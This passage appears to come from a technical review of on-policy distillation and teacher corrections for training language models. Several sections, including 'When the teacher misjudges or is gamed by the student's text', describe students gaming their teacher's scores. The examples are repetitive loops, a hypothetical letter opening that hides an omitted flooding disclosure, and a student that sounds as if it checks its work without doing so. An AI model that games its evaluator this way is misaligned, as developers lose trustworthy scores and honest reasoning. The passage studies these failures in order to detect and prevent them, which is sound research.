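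Another of the company's experiments compared the computation needed to find a good strategy with the computation needed to copy it. The company trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps. The company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could use shorter responses and smaller batches. RL had to find the strategy by trial and error, while the copy got feedback on every token from a model that had already learned it. If no available model has the skill, the trial-and-error search is still necessary.

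A student may need fewer different prompts than a team would expect. In one run, Thinking Machines trained a student on a single calculus question for 20 steps, with 256 new responses at each step, and the student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. The teacher scores different text in each response, so the student can learn more than one answer to the same question. A single question is unlikely to be enough for teaching conduct, because the student has to learn how one principle applies to many kinds of request.

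### Restoring behaviour that training has damaged

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, and began with Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model. Training on the documents improved the model's knowledge of them but made it worse at following instructions. Mixing in chat data written by the original model reduced this decline, but no mixture prevented it entirely.

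The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions. The student also answered more questions about the documents, even though the teacher knew almost nothing about them. The company attributes this second gain to better chat skills, which it says helped the student use its knowledge.

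This looks like the opposite of what happened when researchers used an earlier version of an RL-improved student as its teacher, and the student lost nearly all its gains. The prompts probably explain the difference. Those researchers used mathematics problems, so the teacher was correcting the skill that RL had improved. The chat prompts at Thinking Machines were unrelated to the documents, so the teacher had little opportunity to undo what the student had learned from them. A team that uses an old model as a teacher should therefore leave out prompts on subjects where the student is now better, and test those subjects afterwards.

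SFT on the old model's responses is a weaker substitute for on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own responses, and its ability to follow instructions still declined. This is possibly because any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update moves the model a little and the data become off-policy. On-policy distillation can correct this movement because the fixed teacher keeps scoring the student's current responses.

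### Whether the gains come from the teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, argue that much of the improvement comes from suppressing tokens to which the student assigns low probability, which does not require a teacher. They examined teachers' scores for final answers in mathematics, calling a score noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. The scores were noisy 30.6% of the time for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and 50.6% of the time for one with 235 billion. The larger teacher gave negative scores to almost all answers, right or wrong. Yet a student trained only on responses with noisy scores improved about as much as one trained only on the others.

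They then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of sampled tokens with the lowest student probabilities. The student improved about as much as it did with a teacher's scores. A fixed score of +0.2 made training collapse. Their final method applies a larger penalty at positions where the student is more uncertain. It raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 13.4% to 48.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.1% for on-policy distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

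The noise figures are less damaging than they look. The ice-cube puzzle shows that a teacher may have no reason to penalise a wrong final answer once the reasoning has led to it. A noisy score on the answer is therefore weak evidence about the scores on the reasoning, where the student can learn to avoid the mistake.

The experiments without a teacher are harder to dismiss, but they may mostly show the student recovering a skill it already had. Ding and Zhang trained the Qwen3 model with its long-reasoning mode off. Before this training, the model scored 46.6% with that mode on, close to the 48.9% it reached through their method. Their training also made its responses longer and more reflective. The method improved two Olmo models by 5 to 7 points on the same test, so switching long reasoning back on can't be the whole explanation. Training on a single calculus question also worked, which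 fits the idea that distillation in mathematics draws out abilities the student already has.

Suppressing unlikely tokens can't explain every result. It could not have taught a student the names of functions that appeared after the student's release. It also doesn't readily explain why a student improved by RL fell back to the level of its earlier version when that version was the teacher. In the refusal experiment, the student learned to refuse fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones, but a fixed penalty on unlikely tokens contains no information about which requests are harmful.

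Penalizing less likely tokens without a teacher could do harm when training conduct, because it strengthens the student's existing preferences. That helps only when those preferences are mostly right. In the three-token example, the student gives "dry" the highest probability as the word for a cellar that floods in spring. Penalizing "wet" and "cool" for being less likely makes "dry" even more likely.

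Ding and Zhang's method is still a useful control. A team can train a second copy of the student on the same prompts with a fixed penalty in place of the teacher's scores, then compare the two copies on held-out tests. If they do equally well, the team has no evidence that the teacher taught the student anything, even if both copies improved a lot. The tests should include requests where the student's most likely response is wrong, since that is where it most needs a teacher.

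## Writing corrections of the student's mistakes

A student that almost never discloses the flooding learns little from grades or token scores, because both apply only to what it already writes. A correction adds the missing disclosure at the point where the student's own letter goes wrong. The rewriting step in Anthropic's advice dialogues was such a correction, and nearly all of the benefit depended on it.

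### From a faulty response to a training example

Most versions of the method follow these steps:

1. The current student writes several responses to each request.
2. The developers find the faulty ones by comparing them with a known answer, running tests or using a grader.
3. The teacher looks for the first error in each faulty response.
4. It corrects the response from that point on, or writes a comment about the error.
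5. A separate check confirms that the correction is right.
6. The developers mix the corrections with good responses from the same student.
7. They train the student and collect new responses, because the old ones show mistakes it may no longer make.

The first error matters because later text builds on it. Suppose the student's letter reads: "Thank you for asking about damp. The cellar has been dry all summer, so it would suit your books. The garden gets the sun until six." The advice about the books could do the most damage, but it follows from the first error, the claim that the cellar has been dry. A teacher that changed only the advice would produce a letter saying that the cellar is bad for books because it has been dry.

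A student may respond wrongly because its input lacked information it needed. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system that answers questions about a learner's past work and then gives a lesson. Each task takes several model calls, such as picking out relevant records and answering from them. When a task failed, a reviewing agent examined what each call had received. If the surrounding software had left out a record the model needed, the software was repaired and the case did not become a correction. Training on such a correction would have taught the model to answer without evidence. Similarly, if the seller never mentioned the flooding, a correction to the letter that discloses it teaches the student to invent facts.

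### One letter corrected in four ways

The same faulty letter can produce four kinds of training data.

| Form | What the student is given | Tokens it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | The request | The teacher's whole letter |
| Minimal edit | The request | The whole edited letter, or only the replaced words |
| Comment and revision | The request, the draft and the comment | The student's own revised letter |
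| Preferred and rejected pair | The request | Both letters, from the point where they differ |

For a fresh answer, the teacher ignores the student's draft and writes its own letter, which might begin "Before you decide, you should know that the cellar floods most springs." Training on this letter also teaches the student phrasing unrelated to honesty. The draft is used only to identify that this request needs an example.

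A minimal edit keeps the acceptable parts of the student's letter: "Thank you for asking about damp. The cellar floods most springs, so it would not suit your books. The garden gets the sun until six." The replaced words are "floods most springs" and "not". The developers can train on those words alone, which concentrates the update on the mistake. Training on the whole letter changes the student's other habits very little, because the student wrote most of the other words. The student wrote everything up to "The cellar", so it learns a better continuation at the place where it went wrong.

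A teacher that corrects by commenting might write, "True since June, but the buyer will conclude that the cellar stays dry." The student then uses the comment to revise its own draft. The revision it is trained on stays close to its usual style, but the student has to be capable of using the comment. The developers also have to decide whether to keep the draft and comment in the input during training. Keeping them teaches the student to revise when someone points out an error, while removing them teaches it to write the better letter at the first attempt.

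Preference training, usually with DPO, uses the edited letter as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one. Both letters are identical through "The cellar", so the probabilities of those shared words cancel out in the DPO loss, and the comparison depends on what follows. If the teacher wrote a new letter instead of editing the draft, the two would differ from the first word, and the student might learn to prefer the teacher's greeting.

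### A large teacher correcting small students

Corrections can improve the skill they address and still make a student worse overall. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a student's wrong attempts. The students were small Qwen3.5 models that their developers had already finished training, and the teacher was a frozen model with 27 billion parameters. All the training questions were about images. The researchers also tested the students on text and video, which shows how the training affected skills it did not cover.

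In one version, the teacher read a question and one of the student's wrong attempts, identified the first wrong step, explained the error and completed the solution from there. The researchers kept a correction only if its final answer was right. The student then trained by SFT on both the correction, tagged "correct", and its wrong attempt, tagged "incorrect". In another version, the teacher revised one of its own correct solutions to spell out the steps that the student's attempts had got wrong.

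Other versions used RL and added help to the prompt for some hard questions. A question was hard if the student got it wrong in more than half of its eight attempts. The help could be a hint, a list of the student's wrong attempts, or one right and one wrong attempt, unlabeled and in random order. The student then wrote a new answer and received a reward if it was right. The table gives average scores for the 2-billion-parameter student. All the trained versions returned to hard questions later in the run.

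| Training | Images | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 45.3 | 60.6 |
| SFT on corrections | 57.6 | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| SFT on solutions revised in light of the student's errors | 57.9 | 44.6 | 59.6 |
| RL alone | 59.2 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| RL and SFT on teacher solutions to the hardest questions | 60.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 |
| RL with hints | 60.4 | 47.6 | 61.6 |
| RL with wrong attempts in the prompt | 60.1 | 48.5 | 62.3 |
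| RL with one right and one wrong attempt in the prompt | 60.8 | 49.1 | 62.6 |
| RL with both of these kinds of prompt | 62.0 | 50.4 | 63.2 |

SFT on corrections raised the image score slightly but lowered the other two scores. The 0.8-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern, with its text score falling from 25.2 to 23.8. Adding teacher solutions to RL also raised the image score and lowered the other two.

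This result has some weaknesses as evidence against training on corrections. During training, the student saw its wrong attempt before the correction, but in the tests it had no attempt to correct, so it had practised a somewhat different task. This mismatch can't fully explain the harm, because the revised solutions didn't have it and still did harm. Neither kind of SFT included good answers from the student, and both used at most 96 of the hardest questions per step, while RL learned from the rest as well. The researchers did not test preference pairs.

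The most successful versions resemble a comment followed by the student's own revision. The teacher's words stay in the prompt, and the student writes every token that RL reinforces. These versions also make use of questions that ordinary RL can't learn from because all eight attempts fail. Lee and colleagues found that, among questions the 2-billion-parameter student had failed every time and later tried again, 28% eventually reached a success rate of at least half with no help in the prompt, compared with 4% under RL alone.

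The teacher wrote the hints from a correct solution, without looking at the student's mistake, so they are a weaker test of comments than they seem. Comments on the actual error might work better.

For mathematics or code, a team with a small student has good reason to try these prompts before SFT on corrections, because a program can check the new answer. For the cellar letter, RL would need a grader to judge the revision, and a grader can make errors.

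### Corrections that break right answers

A teacher primed to find mistakes will sometimes change a response that was already right. This matters more as the student improves. Suppose the student gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and the teacher reviews all of them. If the teacher spoils 5% of the right answers and fixes half of the wrong ones, it spoils 45 and fixes 50, so almost half of these changes are harmful.

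Trained students can pick up the same fault. In *THINKTUNING* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), the student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was the same model with four worked examples in its prompt. The student attempted grade-school mathematics problems. For a random share of the attempts, the teacher added first-person feedback that gave an opinion of the attempt, a reason and a way to solve the problem. The student trained on the attempt and the feedback together, as if it had written both.

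RL normally assumes that the student sampled the text, so the researchers gave the teacher's tokens a special weight:

$$w = \frac{p}{\text{sg}(p) + c}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the student gives the token, and sg means that the update calculation treats that $p$ as a constant. The value of $c$ depends on how well the whole response scored. In effect, this multiplies the ordinary update for the token by $p/(p+c)$. With a $c$ of 0.1 (an invented value), a token with a probability of 0.5 gets 83% of the ordinary update, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 9%. This protects the student from large changes caused by unfamiliar text, but it also weakens training on the unlikely tokens, where the student has most to learn.

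On a set of harder mathematics problems, the student scored 47.5%, compared with 45.5% for RL without feedback. On problems like those it had trained on, it scored 74.2%, compared with 78.9% for RL alone. Its largest gain was on graduate-level science questions, where it scored only 28.2%; guessing among four options would give 25%.

RRV and colleagues then read 20 of the easier problems that the student trained with feedback got wrong and the other student got right. The first student had misread the question in 85% of them and added unnecessary steps or checks in 40%. They found that its habit of challenging its own work led it to second-guess correct first steps. Two of the four worked examples had shown the teacher agreeing with a correct attempt, so including some agreement was not enough to prevent this.

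In the training data, this fault appears as corrections of responses that had already passed an independent check. Developers can measure it by including responses known to be right among those the teacher is asked to correct, and counting how many the teacher makes worse. In the trained student, they should count the answers that change from right to wrong after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me double-check", and compare that count with the number that change from wrong to right after such a phrase.

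### Copied words and copied style

The easiest way for a student to use a correct answer is to copy it. Lee and colleagues tested this by varying the prompt. When it included only the teacher's correct response, 88% of the student's answers were right from the start. But GPT-6 Astra classified 87% of the responses as copies, and in later tests without help the student did worse than with RL alone. When the prompt included both right and wrong responses, the student copied 79% of the time if they were labelled and 14% if they weren't, presumably because without labels it had to work out which was correct.

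The student picks up style just as easily. RRV and colleagues rewarded a student for mentioning the South Indian actor Thalapathy Vijay in its mathematical solutions. RL alone never taught it to do so, because it never happened to mention him and so never earned the reward. When the teacher's feedback quoted the actor, the student learned to end its solutions with a line in the style of his films. Feedback can therefore introduce behaviour that the student would never produce on its own, even behaviour unrelated to solving the problem.

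A phrase such as "on reflection" is harder to judge than a film quotation, because it looks like reasoning. Developers can count such phrases in the corrections and in the student's earlier responses. If the phrases become much more common after training, developers can test whether they affect the answer by deleting the passage that follows the phrase and having the student continue from there. If the answer hardly ever changes, the student has probably learned to sound as if it is checking its work without actually checking it. Another warning sign is an edit that changes the greeting, headings and sentence lengths when the mistake was in one clause.

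Better test scores don't prove that a student has learned more than the style of good reasoning. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work by Lippmann and Yang in which students improved even when they trained on text that had the style of good reasoning but ended in wrong answers. Students improved more when the answers were right, so the content mattered too.

### Checking the correction

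A correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Yu and colleagues give the example of $\sqrt{(x-1)^2} = 2$. A teacher asked to explain the answer $x = 3$ can substitute it into the equation and find that it works, without noticing that $x = -1$ works too. The solution is then incomplete, even though every line of the explanation may be true. Yu and colleagues also cite experiments in which instructing a teacher to justify a given answer produced worse training data, even after a filter removed wrong final answers.

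One method has the teacher check its own draft solution one step at a time. For each step, a separate call asks the teacher to derive the result from the problem before comparing it with the draft. The instructions describe the draft as possibly wrong and ask for missing cases and conditions. The researchers then reassemble the steps, apply corrections that are consistent with the rest, and discard solutions with unresolved contradictions. In all 16 comparisons, students trained on these solutions did better than students trained on one overall explanation. The method also uses more calls and different instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to the independent derivation alone. A team could still correct a student's mistakes in the same order, by having the teacher solve the problem before it sees the student's attempt.

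A filter on final answers can also discard useful data. Yu and colleagues added some solutions with wrong final answers to a set of correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all four students when the added solutions contained many valid steps, and fell in all four when they contained few. Checking a correction from the first error onwards is worthwhile, and a long correction with one slip near the end may be worth repairing instead of deleting.

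The cellar letter has no answer key, so a person or a grader other than the teacher can compare the draft and the correction, in random order and without labels, and judge which is more honest. Whoever compares them also needs the original request, because a correction can sound more honest but be less accurate. For example, "The cellar floods to a depth of a foot every April" is a frank admission, but the seller never said it. They should also check any sentence the teacher changed without a reason. Another test is whether the student can produce a better answer after the feedback, which also gives some evidence about the teacher.

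### Mixing in answers the student already gets right

If the training set contains only corrections, nothing in it preserves the student's other skills. Adding good responses from the current student can help, because they resemble what it would write anyway, so training on them helps to keep its existing behaviour. Bai and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful responses into their revisions for a similar reason.

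A similar problem arose in training Aligner, a small model that Jiaming Ji and collaborators introduced in 2024. Aligner reads a question and another model's answer, then writes a better answer, leaving the original model unchanged. Its developers first trained it to copy answers, so that it would tend to leave them alone, and then trained it on corrected ones. Retained answers serve a similar purpose for a student that has to answer questions itself.

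RegulaTutor shows how the mixture might change over several rounds. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and the teacher was Kimi K3. The retained answers were the student's own correct outputs, including correct steps from failed tasks. The researchers reviewed these outputs as well as the corrections, since a task can succeed despite a bad step. The accuracy figures are for questions about the learner's history, and the surrounding software was the same each time.

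| Round | Corrections | Retained answers | Accuracy on 100 development cases | Accuracy on 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | none | 70.7% | 56.2% |
| 1 | 264 | 137 | 76.7% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 87 | 70 | 78.0% | 43.9% |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 83.3% | 43.7% |

Retained answers grew from about a third of the data to half. Accuracy on the development cases rose in every round, but accuracy on the larger test fell by 12.5 points in the second round and did not recover. The model did improve without the software, from 20.0% to 28.2%. Li and colleagues used the same development cases in every round, and those cases had a different source and different graders from the larger test. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. They did not train a version without retained answers, so we don't know how much the mixture helped. But the drop shows that a model can lose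 a skill even when half its training data is good answers.

The retained answers in that study came from the same kinds of task as the corrections, so they didn't cover skills for which the student needed no correction. Those skills got worse when Lee and colleagues trained on images and tested on text. Developers can look for this gap before training by sorting the data by subject and format. If every example is a letter about a house, nothing in the data will preserve the student's arithmetic or its ability to give a one-word answer. They should add good responses to other kinds of ordinary requests and test those skills after every round. They should also set aside a large test set and leave it unused until they have chosen the final model.

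## When the teacher misjudges or is gamed by the student's text

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token based on what the student has already written, even after a mistake the teacher would never make. Its scores can therefore become inaccurate partway through a response, even though its weights stay fixed.

### Mistakes that the teacher begins to continue

*Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows a teacher adopting a student's error within a single answer. The student, working in Korean, kept writing that a regular dodecagon, which has 12 sides, has 10. At the 36th and 180th tokens, the teacher predicted "2" where the student had written "0". At the 314th token, the teacher also predicted "0", even though its prompt contained the problem and a full solution in English.

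The study calls this effect "Teacher Drift", although it is a case of a misled teacher, since the teacher's standard never moved.

To measure the effect, the researchers took problems that the student had got wrong and the teacher could solve from the beginning. They gave the teacher the opening of the student's wrong answer and had it finish. The longer the opening, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. They also tracked how closely the two models agreed about the student's tokens:

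$$C_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi_T(y_s)}{\pi_\theta(y_s)}\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's over the tokens so far. It generally rose towards 1 as answers went on, and sooner in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Telugu. A ratio near 1 does not prove that anything is wrong, because two models also agree about correct steps. The recovery test is better evidence, since every answer in it was wrong.

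Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, ran a similar test with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a separate 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student began solutions to competition problems, and the teacher took over after a varying number of tokens. The teacher's accuracy and its confidence (the probability of its most likely next token) both fell steadily as the student's part grew. The teacher stayed much more confident on its own text, so length alone did not cause the drop. Its confidence jumped as soon as it took over from the student, but the jump was smaller after about 14,000 tokens of the student's text than after 2,000.

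When the teacher is unsure, its scores carry little information. Suppose that after a long, confused letter the teacher gives "dry", "wet" and "cool" a probability of one third each, while the student gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores are −0.74, +0.51 and +1.20. The update favours "cool" only because the student gave it the lowest probability. Liu and colleagues argue that such scores strengthen the student's existing habits. In this example they would seem to make the student less certain, but either way it learns nothing about the flooding.

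They also found that allowing longer responses during training could lower the student's score. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the student scored 45.8% with a limit of 9,000 tokens and 43.3% with a limit of 39,000. That difference is small for a test of 30 problems, and the handover experiment is better evidence for their account.

In one of the two studies, the teacher came to agree with the student's mistakes, while in the other it became unsure. The teacher's confidence alone therefore isn't enough for a team to tell whether the teacher's scores are still useful.

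### Loops that raise agreement

Training can also lead the student to write text that makes the teacher agree with it. This can happen without the student planning it, because the updates reinforce whatever text scores comparatively well.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked a student's responses to a fixed set of mathematics prompts. The share containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to about 48% afterwards. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The researchers used such responses to build prefixes with different numbers of repeats, then measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on the same tokens after each prefix. Sixteen repeats lowered the divergence 63-fold. The teacher also became more certain of the next token, and when it continued the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

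Loops may score well because the repeated tokens bring the average closer to zero. Suppose a student makes a genuine attempt at a problem in 500 tokens, with an average score of −0.4 per token, and then repeats its last sentence for another 4,500 tokens. Both the student and the teacher soon give each repeated token a probability close to 1, so those tokens score about zero. The average for the whole response rises to −0.04, although the solution is no better. The updates make the tokens of the genuine attempt less likely and barely change the probabilities of the repeated ones.

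Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful run with one that collapsed. In the successful run, the teacher was the student's starting model after further RL. In the other, which reproduced a failure that Li and colleagues had reported, Qwen3-4B taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The table shows results on three years of a mathematics competition.

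| Model | Accuracy | Responses that hit the length limit | Responses with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run: teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful run: student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful run: student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed run: student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

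Accuracy rose by 5.2 points in the collapsed run, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have thought the training was working. The loss curves were as smooth as those of the successful run, and the teacher's own answers had no severe repetition, so neither would have raised suspicion.

Cui and colleagues conclude that distillation mostly makes the student more likely to produce what it already writes, whether that is a correct solution or a loop. In two successful runs, they looked for problems that the student could solve only after training. They found none after giving the original student up to 1,024 attempts at each candidate problem and checking the solutions by hand. This is some reason to doubt the Qwen team's suggestion, based on one extra problem, that distillation widened the range of problems its student could solve.

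### Fixed and fresh training data

The collapsed student matched its teacher's preferences while its writing got worse. Such a gap is hard to measure exactly in ordinary training because nobody has the probabilities of an ideal response. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "teacher hacking", avoids this problem by using a third model as the ideal.

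The researchers called this 3-billion-parameter model the oracle and defined its responses as correct. For a news summarisation task, the oracle answered 25,000 prompts, and the researchers trained both an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on the answers. They then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on 200,000 prompts, for 50 passes. On held-out prompts, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle. They defined teacher hacking as the student moving closer to the teacher and further from the oracle.

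Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on one fixed set of the teacher's responses. The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. In ordinary overfitting, the student would instead get worse at matching the teacher on held-out prompts. The hacking did not appear when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses for each pass.

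A fixed set did little harm in the first one to three passes. For a given number of responses, many different prompts gave better results than several responses to each of fewer prompts. If the prompts were fixed, two or three responses to each also helped.

Fresh data can stop a student from fitting the quirks of one set of responses, but it offers much less protection when the fresh responses contain loops that the teacher scores well. In the mathematics experiments, students wrote new responses throughout and still fell into loops. This seems to conflict with Tiapkin and colleagues' finding on fresh data, but their student had already learned from the oracle, wrote short texts such as summaries, and trained on the teacher's full probabilities. The student that collapsed had only been through pretraining, wrote thousands of tokens at a time, and got scores only for the tokens it sampled.

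### How far reverse KL is "unhackable"

A student can get a low reverse KL while repeating itself in a loop, because the teacher gives the next repeat a high probability once all the earlier ones are in its context. Thinking Machines describes reverse KL as "unhackable", in contrast to most reward models, because a low divergence means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. This is also true in a loop, but it doesn't discourage the repetition.

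The claim is sounder for whole responses. If the divergence between the two models' whole responses were zero, the student would write exactly what the teacher writes, equally often, and could not loop more than the teacher does. Suppose the student loops in 48% of its responses and the teacher in 0.1% (an invented figure). The divergence is then at least

$$0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.001} + 0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.999} \approx 2.62 \text{ nats}$$

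Averaged over a response of 20,000 tokens, however, this minimum is only 0.00013 nats per token. Most of the disagreement is in the few tokens where the student starts to repeat itself instead of moving on. A team that logs the average divergence per token could see a figure close to zero and conclude that training had worked.

Making each token's update depend on the rest of the response might not help, because the tokens that started a loop would then benefit from the close agreement inside it, much as short refusals benefited in Strauss and colleagues' experiment.

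Reverse KL is therefore unhackable only in the sense that a student cannot exploit the teacher once it matches the teacher perfectly over whole responses. Training never reaches that point, and a run can go badly wrong along the way. Even a student that matched perfectly would copy the teacher's faults.

### Warning signs

Before any training, a team can sample the student's responses to its own prompts and sort them by the teacher's average score. It can then check whether higher-scoring responses are more often correct, and read the top group. Cui and colleagues sorted responses from the untrained student into ten equal groups this way. For the teacher-student pair that trained successfully, the higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers and shorter responses. For the pair that later collapsed, almost none of the answers in the top group were correct, and long, truncated and repetitive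 answers became more common as scores rose. Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, so a larger teacher would not have solved the problem.

During training, the developers should log the length of responses, the share that hit the length limit, the share with no final answer and the share that repeat a phrase many times. A program can measure all four without a grader. In Yu and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, 65.5% of the student's responses after ordinary on-policy distillation had no final answer in the required format.

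The developers should also plot divergence and the teacher's confidence by position in the response, since an average can hide a useless end behind a good beginning. Every few hundred steps, they can give the teacher the openings of some wrong answers and measure how often it still reaches the right answer. Loops also raise the overlap ratio, so the developers should compute it separately for responses without loops.

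None of these measures of agreement is a good target. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, a 2026 study of selective correction, the run with the highest success rate during training (53.9%) had the lowest agreement with the teacher (57.3%, compared with 62.5% to 78.1% for the others). More agreement therefore need not mean more success, though the comparison doesn't show that this run's method was better, because it used about three times as many of the teacher's tokens.

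Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a sign of hacking that can be detected without an oracle. They plotted the student's held-out distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales. With fresh data, the plot was a straight line, but with fixed data, it bent at around the time hacking set in. A bend is a reason to stop and test the student, but the lack of one is only weak reassurance, because the curves in the collapsed run were smooth.

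These signs come from summaries, translation, mathematics and code. A student that writes letters might game its teacher less visibly. If it learned to begin with "As you asked, I will keep to the good points of the house", the teacher could fail to penalize the letter for never mentioning the cellar. No response would be too long or repetitive. To detect this, developers can list the openings that become more common during training, delete them from the letters and have the teacher score what remains. If the teacher now scores the omission much lower, the opening was misleading it.

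### Leaving out unhealthy text

The simplest remedy is to skip the responses most likely to be faulty. Cui and colleagues repeated the collapsed run but did not train on responses that reached the length limit. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the responses were still used for training. The gain was 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and 0.5 with the 8-billion one. A limit that is too short would also discard good long answers, so the developers should read some of the discarded responses.

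Starting with SFT worked better and prevented the collapse. The student scored 16.4%, partly because it began as a stronger model. It rarely wrote loops, so the teacher had few to reinforce.

Cho and colleagues cut each response where the teacher seemed to start following the student. Their method finds the first position where $C_t$ stays above 0.9 for four tokens in a row and keeps only the text before it. The teacher then finishes the answer. If the result is correct, the student trains on the teacher's predictions for the kept text. The teacher's continuation is only a test, so all the training text is the student's own.

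A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 9.95% accuracy across ten languages with whole responses, 10.76% with shortened ones and 11.60% with only those that passed the recovery test. An 8-billion-parameter student improved only from 22.4% to 22.5% with whole responses, but reached 25.1% with the full method. In English, the method did slightly worse than the best ordinary alternative at all three sizes tested, as one would expect if the teacher is misled less often in English.

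The average cut came only 7% to 10% of the way through a response. Some of the discarded text was probably sound, and even the openings that failed the recovery test helped slightly more than whole responses (10.21%). The method discards many usable scores to avoid the bad ones.

### Changing the scores

Liu and colleagues keep the whole response and try to steer the student towards text that the teacher can judge. Wherever the student is unsure, the method takes its eight most likely next tokens and checks how confident the teacher would be after each. It then adds a bonus for the tokens that would leave the teacher more confident than the rest. A 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six tests rose from 45.8% to 48.4%. For a smaller student, the bonus helped most when the limit was 39,000 tokens, but it lowered the scores on all three competition tests when the limit was 3,000.

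Rewarding the student for raising the teacher's confidence also gave it a new way to game the teacher. When the researchers gave this bonus ten times its usual weight, accuracy on one test fell from 46.7% to 37.1%, and the student began to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence. Such a bonus is risky without a separate check for repetition.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Jin, Min and colleagues, adds forward KL to the usual reverse KL objective at positions where the teacher's predictions have high entropy. They found that reverse KL alone gave unstable signals there.

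Yu and colleagues focus on positions where the student and teacher disagree. In one comparison, training a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on the 60% of positions where it best matched the teacher barely changed its average score, from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training on the 20% with the greatest mismatch raised the score to 14.6%, but the responses became even longer. Li and colleagues had found that training on tokens likely under both models was enough, but in runs where the two models were already compatible.

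Their full method also limits how strongly one bad token can affect the update. It replaces a negative score $a$ with

$$h(a) = 2\left(e^{a/2} - 1\right)$$

The method hardly changes small scores, but it would shrink the −22.5 that Zhang and colleagues observed for an end-of-response token to about −2. It also adds forward KL on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens where the student gives them too little probability. With both changes, the student reached 20.3%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 16.3% for RL on correct answers. The average response shrank from about 22,400 tokens to 7,300. When the teacher and student were closely related, the method beat ordinary distillation by only one point.

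This method still relies on the teacher being right where the two models disagree. It would not help if the teacher wrongly preferred "0" as the last digit of the number of sides in a dodecagon, which has 12.

### Weighting guidance by the outcome

A teacher's advice can be correct and still be bad for a particular student. For example, the teacher may favour the first step of an elegant proof that the student can't finish. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) weights each of the teacher's tokens by how much it helps the student succeed. The weight is the student's chance of success if it takes that token and then finishes the response itself, minus its chance if it chooses its own token.

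Measuring this directly would take a new set of responses at every position. The researchers estimate it from the complete responses they already have, by maximising

$$\frac{\tilde{R}}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[w_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\pi_S$ is the student as it was when it wrote the response. If the response scored below that average, $\tilde{R}$ is negative, and the update moves the student towards tokens to which the teacher gave higher probability than the ones the student wrote. If it scored above the average, the update makes the student's own tokens more likely, especially those to which the teacher also gave high probability. In practice, the researchers cap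 $w_t$ at 4.

When a failed response contains a loop, the formula gives almost no update inside the loop, because the two terms cancel when both models are nearly certain of the same token. The correction comes at the start of the loop, where the teacher would still have written something else. As with GRPO, the student learns nothing from a prompt when every response fails, so a student that starts with almost no correct answers would need SFT or easier prompts first.

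With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the method beat the best alternative by 2.4 and 3.3 points on two mathematics tests. The results for code were mixed, and ordinary forward-KL distillation scored higher on a test of several programming languages. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each method, which may account for some of the differences.

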